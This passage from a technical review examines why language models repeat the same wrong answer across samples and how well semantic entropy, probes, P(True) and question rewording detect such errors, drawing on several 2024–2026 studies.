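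Almost every user of a language model is in that position, because a deployed model has one fixed set of weights. The second term of the formula requires a range of weights, and sampling from a single set doesn't provide one, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The usual ways to get a range are to train several models (a deep ensemble) or to switch off random parts of the network during use (Monte Carlo dropout). They consider both computationally impractical for models with billions of parameters.

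Repeated sampling can still reveal some missing knowledge. During training, a model may learn to spread its probabilities over several answers when the text gives it little information, as with the profession of an unspecified John Smith. Its answers then vary between samples even though its weights are fixed. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they argue that multiple samples make the model's uncertainty visible. The method works only to the extent that the model has learned to spread its probabilities when it lacks knowledge. Mistral-7B probably saw the Frick question without its passage. If so, the question was both ambiguous and obscure, yet the model's answers did not vary as either property would give reason to expect.

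Wang and colleagues use the same formula to explain why the hidden states of a single answer were a poor guide in their experiments. They argue that randomness from each token draw may build up as the answer gets longer, until it outweighs the uncertainty due to missing knowledge. They describe the derivation as heuristic. It applies a framework for models with uncertain weights to models whose weights are known, so it is better read as a suggestion than as a proof.

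### A test made of consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors perform on repeated errors. They started with the model's greedy answer, the one it gives at temperature zero. If that answer was wrong, they drew fifteen more samples at temperature 0.5 and used two-way entailment to check whether all sixteen answers meant the same thing. They called the greedy answer a self-consistent error if all sixteen did, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

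The low temperature lets more errors meet this definition. If a model is choosing between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.82 at temperature 1, that answer has about an even chance of appearing in all fifteen samples at temperature 0.5. At temperature 1, it would have only a 14% chance of appearing in all of ten samples. Some errors that Tan and colleagues count as consistent would therefore have varied under the settings that Wang and colleagues used for the Frick question.

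Their questions come from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. For each model they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers. In one, every wrong answer is a consistent error, and in the other every wrong answer is an inconsistent one. They paired both with the same number of right answers. Llama-3.1-70B did the grading, and a manual check of 300 grades found one disagreement with a human. They then computed semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 0.5, with these AUROCs:

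| Model | SciQ, consistent | SciQ, inconsistent | TriviaQA, consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy detects inconsistent errors very well but does no better than guessing on consistent ones. This difference is largely a result of how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They classed a wrong answer as consistent only if all fifteen samples agreed, then tested whether disagreement among ten samples at the same temperature would reveal the error. Any method that scores disagreement has to fail this test. The inconsistent set is biased the other way, because every error in it had already produced at least one sample with a different answer.

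The selection also explains why most of the figures fall below 0.5. If every consistent error had an entropy of exactly 0, it could tie with a right answer but never score higher. Ties count as half, so the AUROC would be half the share of right answers that also had an entropy of 0. Mistral-12B's 0.36 on SciQ would then mean that about 73% of its right answers were unanimous and the rest had higher entropy than the errors. This estimate is only approximate. Two of the figures exceed 0.5, so some errors that were unanimous over fifteen samples must have had non-zero entropy over ten, either because a new sample differed or because the grouping program separated answers with the same meaning.

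Tan and colleagues say that methods based on agreement inherently fail on these errors. Their matched sets are more informative about detectors that don't use agreement, such as probes, because the way the sets were selected doesn't guarantee that those detectors will fail.

AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so a detector's score on a mixed set is the average of its scores on the two kinds of error, weighted by the share of each. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy would score about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were consistent and about 0.67 if half were, assuming the right answers are similar in each case.

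*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) uses a selection that is fairer to the detector because it applies the same cut-off to right and wrong answers. It keeps only answers that the model gave with a probability of at least 0.95, and tests whether agreement among samples can distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.535 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, the cut-off removes most of the variation that the detector needs, so a result near 0.5 is unsurprising.

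### Tests that do not select for agreement

A less circular test uses questions chosen without first checking whether the model repeats itself. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around popular misconceptions. They drew five samples per question at temperature 0.7 and grouped them by two-way entailment. The AUROC was 0.58, and it ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across the four models they compared, from the very old GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B. Probes on the models' hidden states did far better.

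Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, with a mean entropy of 0.115 compared with 0.060, but both figures are far below the maximum of about 1.61 for five samples. The spread within each group was also larger than the gap between the groups, so a typical wrong answer varied about as much as a typical right one.

TruthfulQA's designers also selected their material, looking for questions that draw out confident falsehoods, so the result is weak evidence of how semantic entropy performs on ordinary questions. But they selected questions rather than individual errors, so the models' wrong answers could still vary, which Tan and colleagues' filter prevented.

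The sampling settings probably contributed to the low score. Cho and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 0.9, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9 and discards the rest. In the earlier example of a choice between 0.9 and 0.1, temperature 0.7 raises the leading answer to 0.96, and the cut-off then removes the alternative, so five samples would always agree. At temperature 1 without a cut-off, all five would give the leading answer only 59% of the time. It's also unclear how Cho and colleagues decided which generated answers were right, since their main experiments use answers supplied with the questions. The figure of 0.58 is therefore suggestive, and a repeat at temperature 1 with more samples might give a somewhat higher score.

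*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) describes a system that draws five samples from a small model at temperature 0.7 and passes the question to a larger model if their semantic entropy exceeds a threshold. With Gemma3-1B as the small model, entropy was near zero on all five question sets, although the model got between 35% and 60% of the questions wrong, so the system did not pass questions on as intended. Accuracy stayed the same on three sets and fell slightly on the other two.

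The study is small, with 20 to 50 questions per set for each pair of models, and one of its examples is inconsistent. Another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which implies near certainty. Its five samples for the same question were D, A, B, D and C. If the model had given "D" a probability above 0.999, five draws at temperature 0.7 would almost always have been identical. Either the samples came from a different prompt or a longer output, or the token figure is wrong. The Gemma result doesn't depend on that figure, but it needs a larger test before anyone treats it as a property of the model.

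## What makes a model repeat the same wrong answer

Repeated sampling misses an error when the model gives one wrong answer a probability close to 1. Researchers disagree about how the probability gets that high. The model may have learned a false fact, or a text in the prompt may have misled it. The prompt's wording may have led it away from an answer it gives elsewhere, or a familiar association may have outweighed the details of the question. One error can fit several of these explanations, and few of the experiments supporting these explanations measured repetition directly.

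### False facts learned in training

Wang and colleagues list four causes of hallucination: false knowledge in the model, too little knowledge or reasoning ability, too much randomness, and a lack of faithfulness, for example to the supplied text. They argue that uncertainty often reveals the last three, while false knowledge usually comes with low uncertainty. This makes sense because a language model learns to continue text. If its training text often repeated a falsehood and rarely contradicted it, the model gives the false continuation a high probability, just as it would a true one.

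Outdated facts are the clearest example. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was, and it answered "Joe Biden", which was right when it was trained. Popular misconceptions are another. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues found that wrong answers varied only slightly more than right ones, as one would expect if the models had learned the misconceptions.

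Wang and colleagues offer less evidence for their rule about low uncertainty. They argue for it from the examples in their paper, and did not test what Mistral-7B had stored about any of the questions. Without such a test, the argument can become circular. If we conclude that a model has stored a falsehood whenever it repeats a wrong answer, no repeated error can count against the rule.

Of their twelve examples, only the Frick question combines a wrong answer with the lowest possible uncertainty score, and it may not fit the rule. If the prompt contained the passage, the model misread or ignored it, which is a lack of faithfulness. If the prompt contained only the question and the model guessed from the wording, the cause was missing knowledge. Uncertainty is supposed to reveal both problems, yet the ten answers showed no uncertainty. The case fits only if the model had learned that Frick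 removed corrupt officers. "Often" and "usually" allow for exceptions, so one question can't refute the rule, but it would be a poor illustration of it.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) describe four categories of hallucination in *HACK*. In one, the model lacks the right answer but is certain of a wrong one. They suggest that the model may have memorised false information or confidently made up something plausible.

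The two possibilities call for different remedies. Wang and colleagues recommend knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a particular fact, and retrieval, which adds documents to the prompt. Editing could correct a false belief about Frick, but if the model was guessing, there is no false belief to correct. Retrieval could help in either case if the retrieved text is right and the model follows it.

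### Passages that mislead

Retrieved text can also cause the error. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the question about the president and added a claim that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, Qwen2.5-7B named Oliver Trump as president. The raw scores for this answer were higher than those for "Joe Biden".

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a plausible but false text for each question. Three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and the Arabic-centred Fanar1-9b) then answered each question 15 times with no text, 15 times with the correct text and 15 times with the false one. GPT-4.1 mini also graded the answers. The researchers classed a question as mostly right if more than 60% of its answers were correct, and as mostly wrong if fewer than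 40% were.

The share of right answers was close to 1 for many questions with the correct text, close to 0 for many with the false text, and more spread out with no text. Zhou and colleagues then looked at the questions that the false text had turned from mostly right to mostly wrong. On these questions, uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models, most sharply in Gemma3-12B, even though the text conflicted with what the models had learned. It changed less in a fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Zhou and colleagues show these shifts as curves, so it is hard to say how large they were.

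The prompt told the models to answer only with facts from the sources, and to say they didn't know if the sources weren't enough. A model that repeated the false text was therefore following instructions, and people who supply documents usually want a model to rely on them. The experiment shows that a bad document can produce confident errors, but it doesn't show that models misread their sources.

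Low uncertainty in this study also doesn't mean that the samples agreed. Zhou and colleagues calculate a score for each token from its logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities:

EU = K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

Here the sum runs over the K largest logits, a₁ to a_K. Suppose that K is 2 and the logits are 10 and 8. The uncertainty is 2/20, or 0.10. If both logits rise by 10, the uncertainty falls to 2/40, or 0.05. But probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so in a choice between the two tokens, the first has a probability of about 0.88 in both cases, and the samples would vary by the same amount.

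The grades don't show whether the model repeated the same wrong answer either, because 15 wrong answers could all be different. They were probably similar, since each false text pointed towards a particular wrong answer, but the study didn't measure this.

If Mistral-7B had the passage about Frick, it made the opposite mistake, answering from its training even though the passage contained the right answer. Models that accept even invented claims from a text seem unlikely to ignore a true one ten times in a row. This also suggests that the prompt contained only the question, but the evidence is weak because the models and instructions were different.

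### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In *HACK* and an earlier study, researchers found confident errors on questions that the same model answers correctly under another prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, call them "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". They deliberately exclude cases where the model has learned a false answer, so their account covers a different set of errors from the one that Wang and colleagues describe. The procedure is nearly the same in the two studies:

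1. Show the model three solved examples and then the question. Collect one answer at temperature zero and five at temperature 0.5. If all six match the reference exactly, count the answer as known.
2. Ask the question again at temperature zero, with a different introduction and one solved example. Keep the questions that the model now gets wrong.
3. Measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples at temperature 1.
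4. Call an error certain if its score passes a cut-off. The cut-off is the one that best separates right answers from errors in a sample with equal numbers of both.

One of the new introductions is written as if by a child who wants help with a school project. Another describes a test in which Bob, a weaker student than Alice, will "try his best", and includes deliberate typing errors. *HACK* adds instructions to be truthful and a set of realistic requests for help. None of the new introductions is designed to elicit a particular wrong answer.

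Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When told to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox" instead. Under a similar instruction, Mistral-7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

The table gives the share of known questions that each model got wrong with the new introductions in *HACK*:

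| Model | TriviaQA, realistic | TriviaQA, Alice and Bob | Natural Questions, realistic | Natural Questions, Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 12.3% |

The models may have made some of the errors in the Alice and Bob columns because they were playing the part of a weak student. But the realistic prompts contain no such character and led to nearly as many errors. Between 9% and 43% of the errors with realistic prompts passed the cut-off for certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports a similar range of 10% to 40%.

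### What "known" and "certain" mean here

Requiring six matching answers is a less strict test of knowledge than it seems. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong one-token answer with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to about 0.84, and all five samples are right 43% of the time. The answer at temperature zero is also right. A question that the model gets wrong three times in ten at temperature 1 can therefore count as known, and a small change in the prompt may be enough to make the model answer it wrongly.

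In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues checked the classification with steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states as it runs. Their vector was the difference between the average states for right answers and for errors. Steering can't supply a fact the model never learned, so it should help more when the model knows the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on TriviaQA questions whose answers the model knew, and 5% to 7% on those it didn't know.

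The difference is in the expected direction for every model and prompt type. But steering left about four in five of the "known" errors uncorrected. Steering may also work better on those questions simply because the model was already close to giving the right answer. Knowledge in these studies is probably a matter of degree.

A model can count as certain of an answer without repeating it every time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* set the cut-off for certainty at a first-token probability of 0.5 for Mistral-7B with the child's introduction. If the first token decides the answer, an answer with probability 0.5 appears in all ten samples about once in a thousand attempts. Errors by the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions are closer to the Frick case. About 20% of them had a first-token probability of at least 0.9, and an answer with probability 0.9 appears in all ten samples 35% of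 the time.

Correct answers can also be graded as errors, even though Simhi and colleagues removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because they might have been correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* prints six examples of errors made with high certainty, and two of those answers look right. Asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma first answered "biodiversity", which matched the reference, and then "species richness", which is the better term. The other question asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the supposed error is Molly Parker, who played the same character in the 2018 remake. Six examples are too few to estimate how often this happens.

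Both studies address the objection that high-certainty errors are just noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* compares the high-certainty errors made with the child's introduction and with the Alice and Bob story. Of all the errors in either group, 27% were in both, compared with 3.6% for random groups of errors of the same size. If each introduction produced 100 high-certainty errors, about 43 would be common to both, compared with about 7 by chance.

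This shows that the errors aren't random, but certainty explains only part of the overlap. For the same number of the model's least certain errors, the overlap was 18%, or about 30 in 100. Some questions are evidently difficult for the model under both introductions, however sure it is. More than half of the high-certainty errors under one introduction are not high-certainty errors under the other, so the model's certainty often depends on how someone asks the question.

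### How many repeated errors this could explain

Errors on known questions are a small part of all errors. The six-answer test in *HACK* classified 7,108 Natural Questions items as known for Mistral-7B, while the model gave no right answer to another 14,689. With realistic prompts, it got 9.2% of the known questions wrong, or about 650. About 40% of those errors, or roughly 260, had high certainty, measured by first-token probability.

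If the model gave a wrong answer with certainty on more than 1.8% of the 14,689 unknown questions, those errors would outnumber the ones it makes with certainty on questions whose answers it knows. The TriviaQA figures give nearly the same threshold. The real rate is probably higher, since a model that lacks an answer can still have learned a false one or settled on an obvious guess. The model therefore probably doesn't know the right answer when it makes most repeated errors on questions of this kind.

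These errors are still troubling because giving the model more facts wouldn't necessarily prevent them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tests three rules that make a model abstain when it seems uncertain, based on token probability, entropy and how much its sampled answers vary. All three missed a considerable share of the errors, and the rule based on variation performed worst.

In *HACK*, two prompting techniques, one of which asked the model to reflect on its answer, dealt with the fewest high-certainty errors. Rules based on uncertainty dealt with more, and classifiers trained on hidden states dealt with the most. Raising the proportion of high-certainty errors in a classifier's training examples to 65% improved on the existing methods by 1% to 5%. The uncertainty rules did poorly partly because the researchers selected the errors for high certainty, as in Tan and colleagues' test. This selection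 didn't put the prompting techniques at the same disadvantage.

### Associations that outweigh the question

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, propose a mechanism for such errors. In one example, a model has to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records and did not play with the All-Stars. Both men recorded for Warner, but Clapton is connected with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart. The model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that its training text linked Clapton more strongly to the label, and that this link outweighed the condition that ruled him out.

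They call the association through which a model retrieves an answer a key. If the model can retrieve both answers, its preference depends on which key the question activates more strongly:

P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ [π(right) / π(wrong)] × [P(question | right) / P(question | wrong)]

The first ratio compares how common the two associations were in training. The second compares how strongly the question's words are linked to each. The formula relies on the assumption that the influence of those words depends on how often they appeared with each association in the training text.

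Suppose Clapton's association is three times as common as Stewart's, and the label's name goes with Clapton twice as strongly as with Stewart. The odds are then 6 to 1 for Clapton. The condition about the All-Stars, which a person would treat as decisive, is one more factor in the formula. If it favours Stewart by 4 to 1, the odds are still 6 to 4 for Clapton, and the model chooses him 60% of the time. If the model gives the condition almost no weight and the other factors come to 49 to 1, it chooses Clapton 98% of the time, and ten samples usually all agree.

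Tong and colleagues tested parts of this account on ScientistQA, a question set designed to separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it. They replaced the input vector of one keyword, such as an award or a university, with an average vector that carries no particular meaning. This changed the model's preference between the two candidates, measured in log-likelihood per token, by an average of 0.45 when its original answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right.

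In another test, Tong and colleagues had the model describe each candidate. It mentioned the keyword more often for the person it belonged to than for the other candidate, by 34 percentage points for questions it had got wrong and 32 for those it had got right. Strong associations are therefore not in themselves a sign of error, as they acknowledge. They did find that keyword pairs pulled in opposite directions somewhat more often in wrong answers (19.3%) than in right ones (13.7%).

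The study also changed the associations directly by continuing to train three existing models on texts about 50 invented pairs of people who shared certain facts. The texts varied in how much more often one person appeared with a shared fact than the other did. The models' preferences shifted towards the person who appeared with the fact more often. When the imbalance was greatest, the shift was 0.56 for Ministral-3, 0.23 for Qwen2.5 and 0.06 for Llama-3.2. For a one-token answer, these shifts multiply the odds by about 1.76, 1.26 and 1.07. This is the study's best evidence that frequency has a causal effect, but the effect on Llama-3.2 was slight, and a short period of extra training is only a rough substitute for the original training.

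These experiments help explain why a model favors a wrong answer over a right one. They don't show how often that preference is strong enough for the model to give the same wrong answer in every sample, because Tong and colleagues measured preferences between two candidate answers, not agreement among repeated answers.

The answer about Frick could easily come from an association between police dismissals and corruption. Unlike in the Clapton case, Mistral-7B may never have learned the right answer. If so, no other association competed with the obvious one, which could explain why the model never gave a different answer.

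### One reading of an ambiguous instruction

Ambiguity can make answers vary, but not if one reading is much more common than the others. Problem 163 in HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 Python exercises, asks for a function that returns the "even digits" between two numbers. The natural mistake is to return the even numbers instead. Both readings give 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the inputs 2 and 8. For 10 and 14, the mistaken program returns 10, 12 and 14, but the correct result is an empty list because none of these is a single digit.

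In Code-MUE, a study of uncertainty in generated code, the programs sampled for this problem had an entropy of only 0.0485, and none was correct. If this entropy works like semantic entropy and the programs fell into two groups, one group had about 99% of the probability. The programs presumably returned even numbers.

The exercise includes 10 and 14 as an example, so the full instruction isn't really ambiguous. As with Clapton, the model seems to have chosen a familiar reading despite an explicit detail that rules it out. But a programmer given only the sentence about even digits might well make the same choice, and one could reasonably blame the person who wrote it. The question about Frick is similarly ambiguous without its passage.

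### Telling the explanations apart

A few experiments could show which explanation is right for a particular question. Mistral-7B's weights are public, so researchers could run these experiments on the Frick question. They would draw perhaps 50 answers at temperature 1 from each version of the prompt, group them by meaning, and count how many give the corrupt answer.

The simplest change is to remove or add the passage. If the model answers "the corrupt" without the passage and "republicans" with it, the original error was probably a closed-book guess or a false memory. If it answers "the corrupt" even with the passage, it is failing to use a text that contains the answer.

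When a model answers correctly with the passage, it may be taking the answer from the passage or from what it learned in training. To find out which, the researchers could replace "republican" in the passage with a word that no history book would use there, such as "left-handed". If the answer becomes "anyone he suspected of being left-handed", the model is using the passage. If the answer is still "republicans", it is relying on its training.

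Rewording the question can show whether the wrong answer comes from a false belief about Frick or from an association with the police. One version would replace his name with an invented surname. If the model still answers "the corrupt", it doesn't need a belief about Frick to produce that answer. Another version would name Wilhelm Frick, Thuringia and 1930, and ask whom he dismissed. If the model then reliably answers "republicans", it had the knowledge but the original question didn't elicit it.

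| Explanation | Supporting result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact about Frick | The error survives rewordings that give his full name, but not an invented surname | An invented surname gets the same answer |
| Misread passage | The error remains when the passage is in the prompt | The answer follows the altered passage |
| Error despite knowledge | A neutral rewording reliably produces "republicans" | No neutral rewording produces it |
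| Association with the wording | An invented surname gets the same answer, and a new phrase for "remove from the police force" changes it | The answer depends on the name and survives new phrasing |

A single changed answer would be weak evidence, because harmless changes to a prompt can also change answers. In *HACK*, the errors made under any two kinds of realistic prompt overlapped by only 30% to 50%. Each experiment therefore needs several versions and a control. The control Tong and colleagues used would work here. As well as neutralising each keyword, they neutralised an equally long stretch of nearby text that shouldn't matter.

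The results could also be mixed. If a model has a weak false belief about Frick and the wording of the question strengthens it, both the name and the phrase would affect the answer. To find out how common each cause is, researchers would have to repeat these experiments on a large, hand-checked sample of consistent errors.

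## Whether other signals can catch a repeated error

When a model gives the same answer ten times, comparing those responses cannot show that the answer is wrong. Researchers have looked for signs of error in the model's hidden states, its answers to an altered question, a second model, and documents that contain the fact.

### What probes find in the hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden state whether an answer is right. It can still work when the model repeats the same answer, because it uses the direction of the hidden-state vector, which effective rank discards.

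Cho and colleagues trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA for 11 models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B. They gave each model a question followed by one of the right or wrong answers supplied with the dataset, then fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state at the last token. No question appeared in both the training and the test data. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B. Semantic entropy did little better than guessing on the same questions.

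An even simpler rule worked about as well. Cho and colleagues reduced the vectors to a few dimensions, averaged those of the right answers and those of the wrong ones, and scored each new answer by its distances from the two averages:

confidence = e^(−r) / (e^(−r) + e^(−w))

The confidence depends on r, the distance from the average right answer, and w, the distance from the average wrong one. For example, if r is 2 and w is 3, the confidence is 0.73. On GPT-2, 25 labelled answers gave an AUROC of 0.69, and 100 gave 0.76.

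The direction that separates right answers from wrong ones also slightly affects what a model answers. When Cho and colleagues added this direction to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B, the error rate on TruthfulQA fell from 56% to 52%. Subtracting the direction raised the error rate to 61%, while random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

Tan and colleagues tested probes on consistent errors alone, using the models' own answers. Their probe was a small neural network that used the hidden state at the answer's last token. Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86 when they trained and tested it on the same question set, and between 0.69 and 0.79 when they trained it on SciQ and tested it on TriviaQA, or the reverse. These scores are 0.06 to 0.18 lower than the probes' scores on inconsistent errors, but far above those of semantic entropy, which were near 0.5.

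### Wrong answers that resemble recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that such probes mostly detect something other than truth. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but the model has drawn on a real association between Obama and Chicago, as it would to state correctly that he lived there. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. If the model instead names a city for someone it knows nothing about, the hallucination is unassociated.

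To sort errors into these groups, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name. Attention is the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. They then measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted, and classed an error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for right answers.

Their 12,293 prompts came from Wikidata, a database of facts. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of them correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. For each type of error, Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of that type, then tested them on 200 of each. The AUROCs were:

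| Signal | LLaMA-3-8B, associated | LLaMA-3-8B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state, subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

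Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. An attempt to train LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions supports this. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It therefore barely distinguished questions that had led to associated errors from those it had answered correctly.

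Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, which people probably ask about more often.

### How far the results conflict

The results conflict less than the papers' titles and abstracts suggest. An earlier version of the same work, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), called the hidden states of right answers and associated errors "indistinguishable". The later version changed this to "largely overlap", which better fits an AUROC of 0.69. Tan and colleagues' lowest score on consistent errors was also 0.69.

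| | Cho and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Cheang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | TruthfulQA | SciQ, TriviaQA | Wikidata prompts |
| Wrong answers | Supplied with the questions | The model's own, repeated | The model's own, tied to the subject |
| Layer | Best of all layers | Best of all layers | Last |
| AUROC | 0.80–0.97 | 0.69–0.86 | 0.63–0.69 |

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of layer. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the best layer for every model with at least a billion parameters was 46% to 75% of the way through the network, so a probe on the last layer may miss part of the signal. Cheang and colleagues also selected errors that depended on the subject more than the average right answer did, which makes these errors hard to distinguish from right answers using any signal related to recall.

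Cho and colleagues' scores, on the other hand, may be too optimistic. Many right answers on TruthfulQA deny a popular belief, so a probe could partly be learning to recognise denials. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as an explanation and showed that their probe handled paraphrases, but paraphrasing an answer doesn't change whether it is a denial. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred badly, with an average AUROC on three other question sets of between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several question sets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models they tested.

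Tan and colleagues' test is the most relevant to repeated errors. It shows that hidden states contain some usable evidence, but not that this evidence is about truth. Some consistent errors may be stereotyped guesses that involve little recall, and a probe could catch those for the reason Cheang and colleagues give. Sorting Tan and colleagues' errors by Cheang and colleagues' method would show how much of the probes' success comes from such guesses.

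The Frick answer doesn't fit neatly into either of Cheang and colleagues' groups. If Mistral-7B would answer "the corrupt" for any surname, the error is unassociated, and a probe might catch it. But unassociated errors in their experiments tended to have widely spread probabilities, whereas the Frick answers did not vary.

### Asking the model if its answer is true

A model can also judge its own answer. In the P(True) method, the model is shown the question and a proposed answer, followed by the options (A) true and (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "A". This takes one extra step and no training, but it requires access to token probabilities.

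Tan and colleagues tested P(True), which asks the model to judge whether an answer is true, on consistent errors. Its AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.66 on SciQ and between 0.68 and 0.75 on TriviaQA. The average probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no second prompt, scored between 0.46 and 0.63 over the two sets. Asking the model to judge an answer therefore reveals some doubt that the token probabilities did not. Probes trained on one question set and tested on the other still beat P(True) in seven of eight comparisons.

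P(True) works much less well on popular misconceptions, since a model that has learned a misconception will usually also rate it as true. With Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues found that P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, about as good as their hidden-state method. On TruthfulQA, they report 0.64 for the same model in one comparison and 0.48 in another.

### Clipping extreme activations

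Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to make overconfident models vary their answers in *INSIDE*. They noticed that the second-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B produced many extreme values, and suspected that these made the model repeat itself. They kept a running record of the hidden states of 3,000 tokens. If a value fell within the highest or lowest 0.2% for its position in the vector, they replaced it with the value at the cut-off. They then sampled ten answers and measured their spread as usual.

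Clipping raised AUROC in all 12 tested combinations of model, question set and detector, but only by 0.6 to 1.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. The tests mixed all kinds of errors, so the gain on repeated errors could be larger or smaller.

The method can help only if clipping changes the words the model generates. Like a higher temperature, clipping may also make right answers vary.

### Rewording the question

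Resampling leaves the prompt unchanged, so it can't show that an answer depends on the prompt's exact wording. SAC3, a method that Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, asks the question in several equivalent forms and compares the answers. It also puts the question to a second model. If the first model answers "the corrupt" to one wording and "republicans" to another, the conflict reveals an error that ten samples from the original prompt would not. Tan and colleagues say that comparing answers from two models in this way takes 10 to 20 extra generations per question, which they consider impractical for real-time use.

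Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, combine rewording with semantic entropy. (Their lead author is not the Tong of *When the Wrong Key Wins*.) Their program works in four steps:

1. Ask a model for paraphrases of the question. Keep three whose similarity to the original, measured by comparing sentence vectors, is between 0.6 and 0.95, so that they are neither copies nor different questions.
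2. Sample eight answers to each paraphrase at temperature 0.8, which gives 24 answers.
3. Group the answers by meaning, using exact matches, sentence vectors and two-way entailment together, then regroup doubtful pairs if that makes the groups more coherent.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

They tested it on 500 SQuAD questions, with and without the passages, and reported results with each change made separately. This makes it possible to see what rewording contributes. The AUROCs were:

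| Method | Llama3-8B, passage | Qwen3-14B, passage | Llama3-8B, no passage | Qwen3-14B, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.614 | 0.533 | 0.766 | 0.669 |
| With rewording | 0.547 | 0.575 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| With better grouping | 0.730 | 0.706 | 0.801 | 0.701 |
| With both | 0.711 | 0.705 | 0.806 | 0.754 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from better grouping. Rewording alone lowered the score in three of the four columns. Combined with better grouping, rewording raised the score for Qwen3-14B without the passage but otherwise made little difference. On TriviaQA, it added 0.054 to Qwen3-14B's score and almost nothing to Llama3-8B's.

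The scores with the passage are the most relevant to misreadings but also the noisiest. The F1 scores, which combine the share of warnings that are justified with the share of errors caught, imply that at most about 80 of Llama3-8B's 500 answers and 37 of Qwen3-14B's were wrong. With 37 errors, a difference of 0.04 means little. Tong, Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the rarity of errors, but rarity makes an AUROC less precise, not lower. It seems more likely that the errors a model still makes when it has the passage tend to be stable.

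### When rewording leaves the error in place

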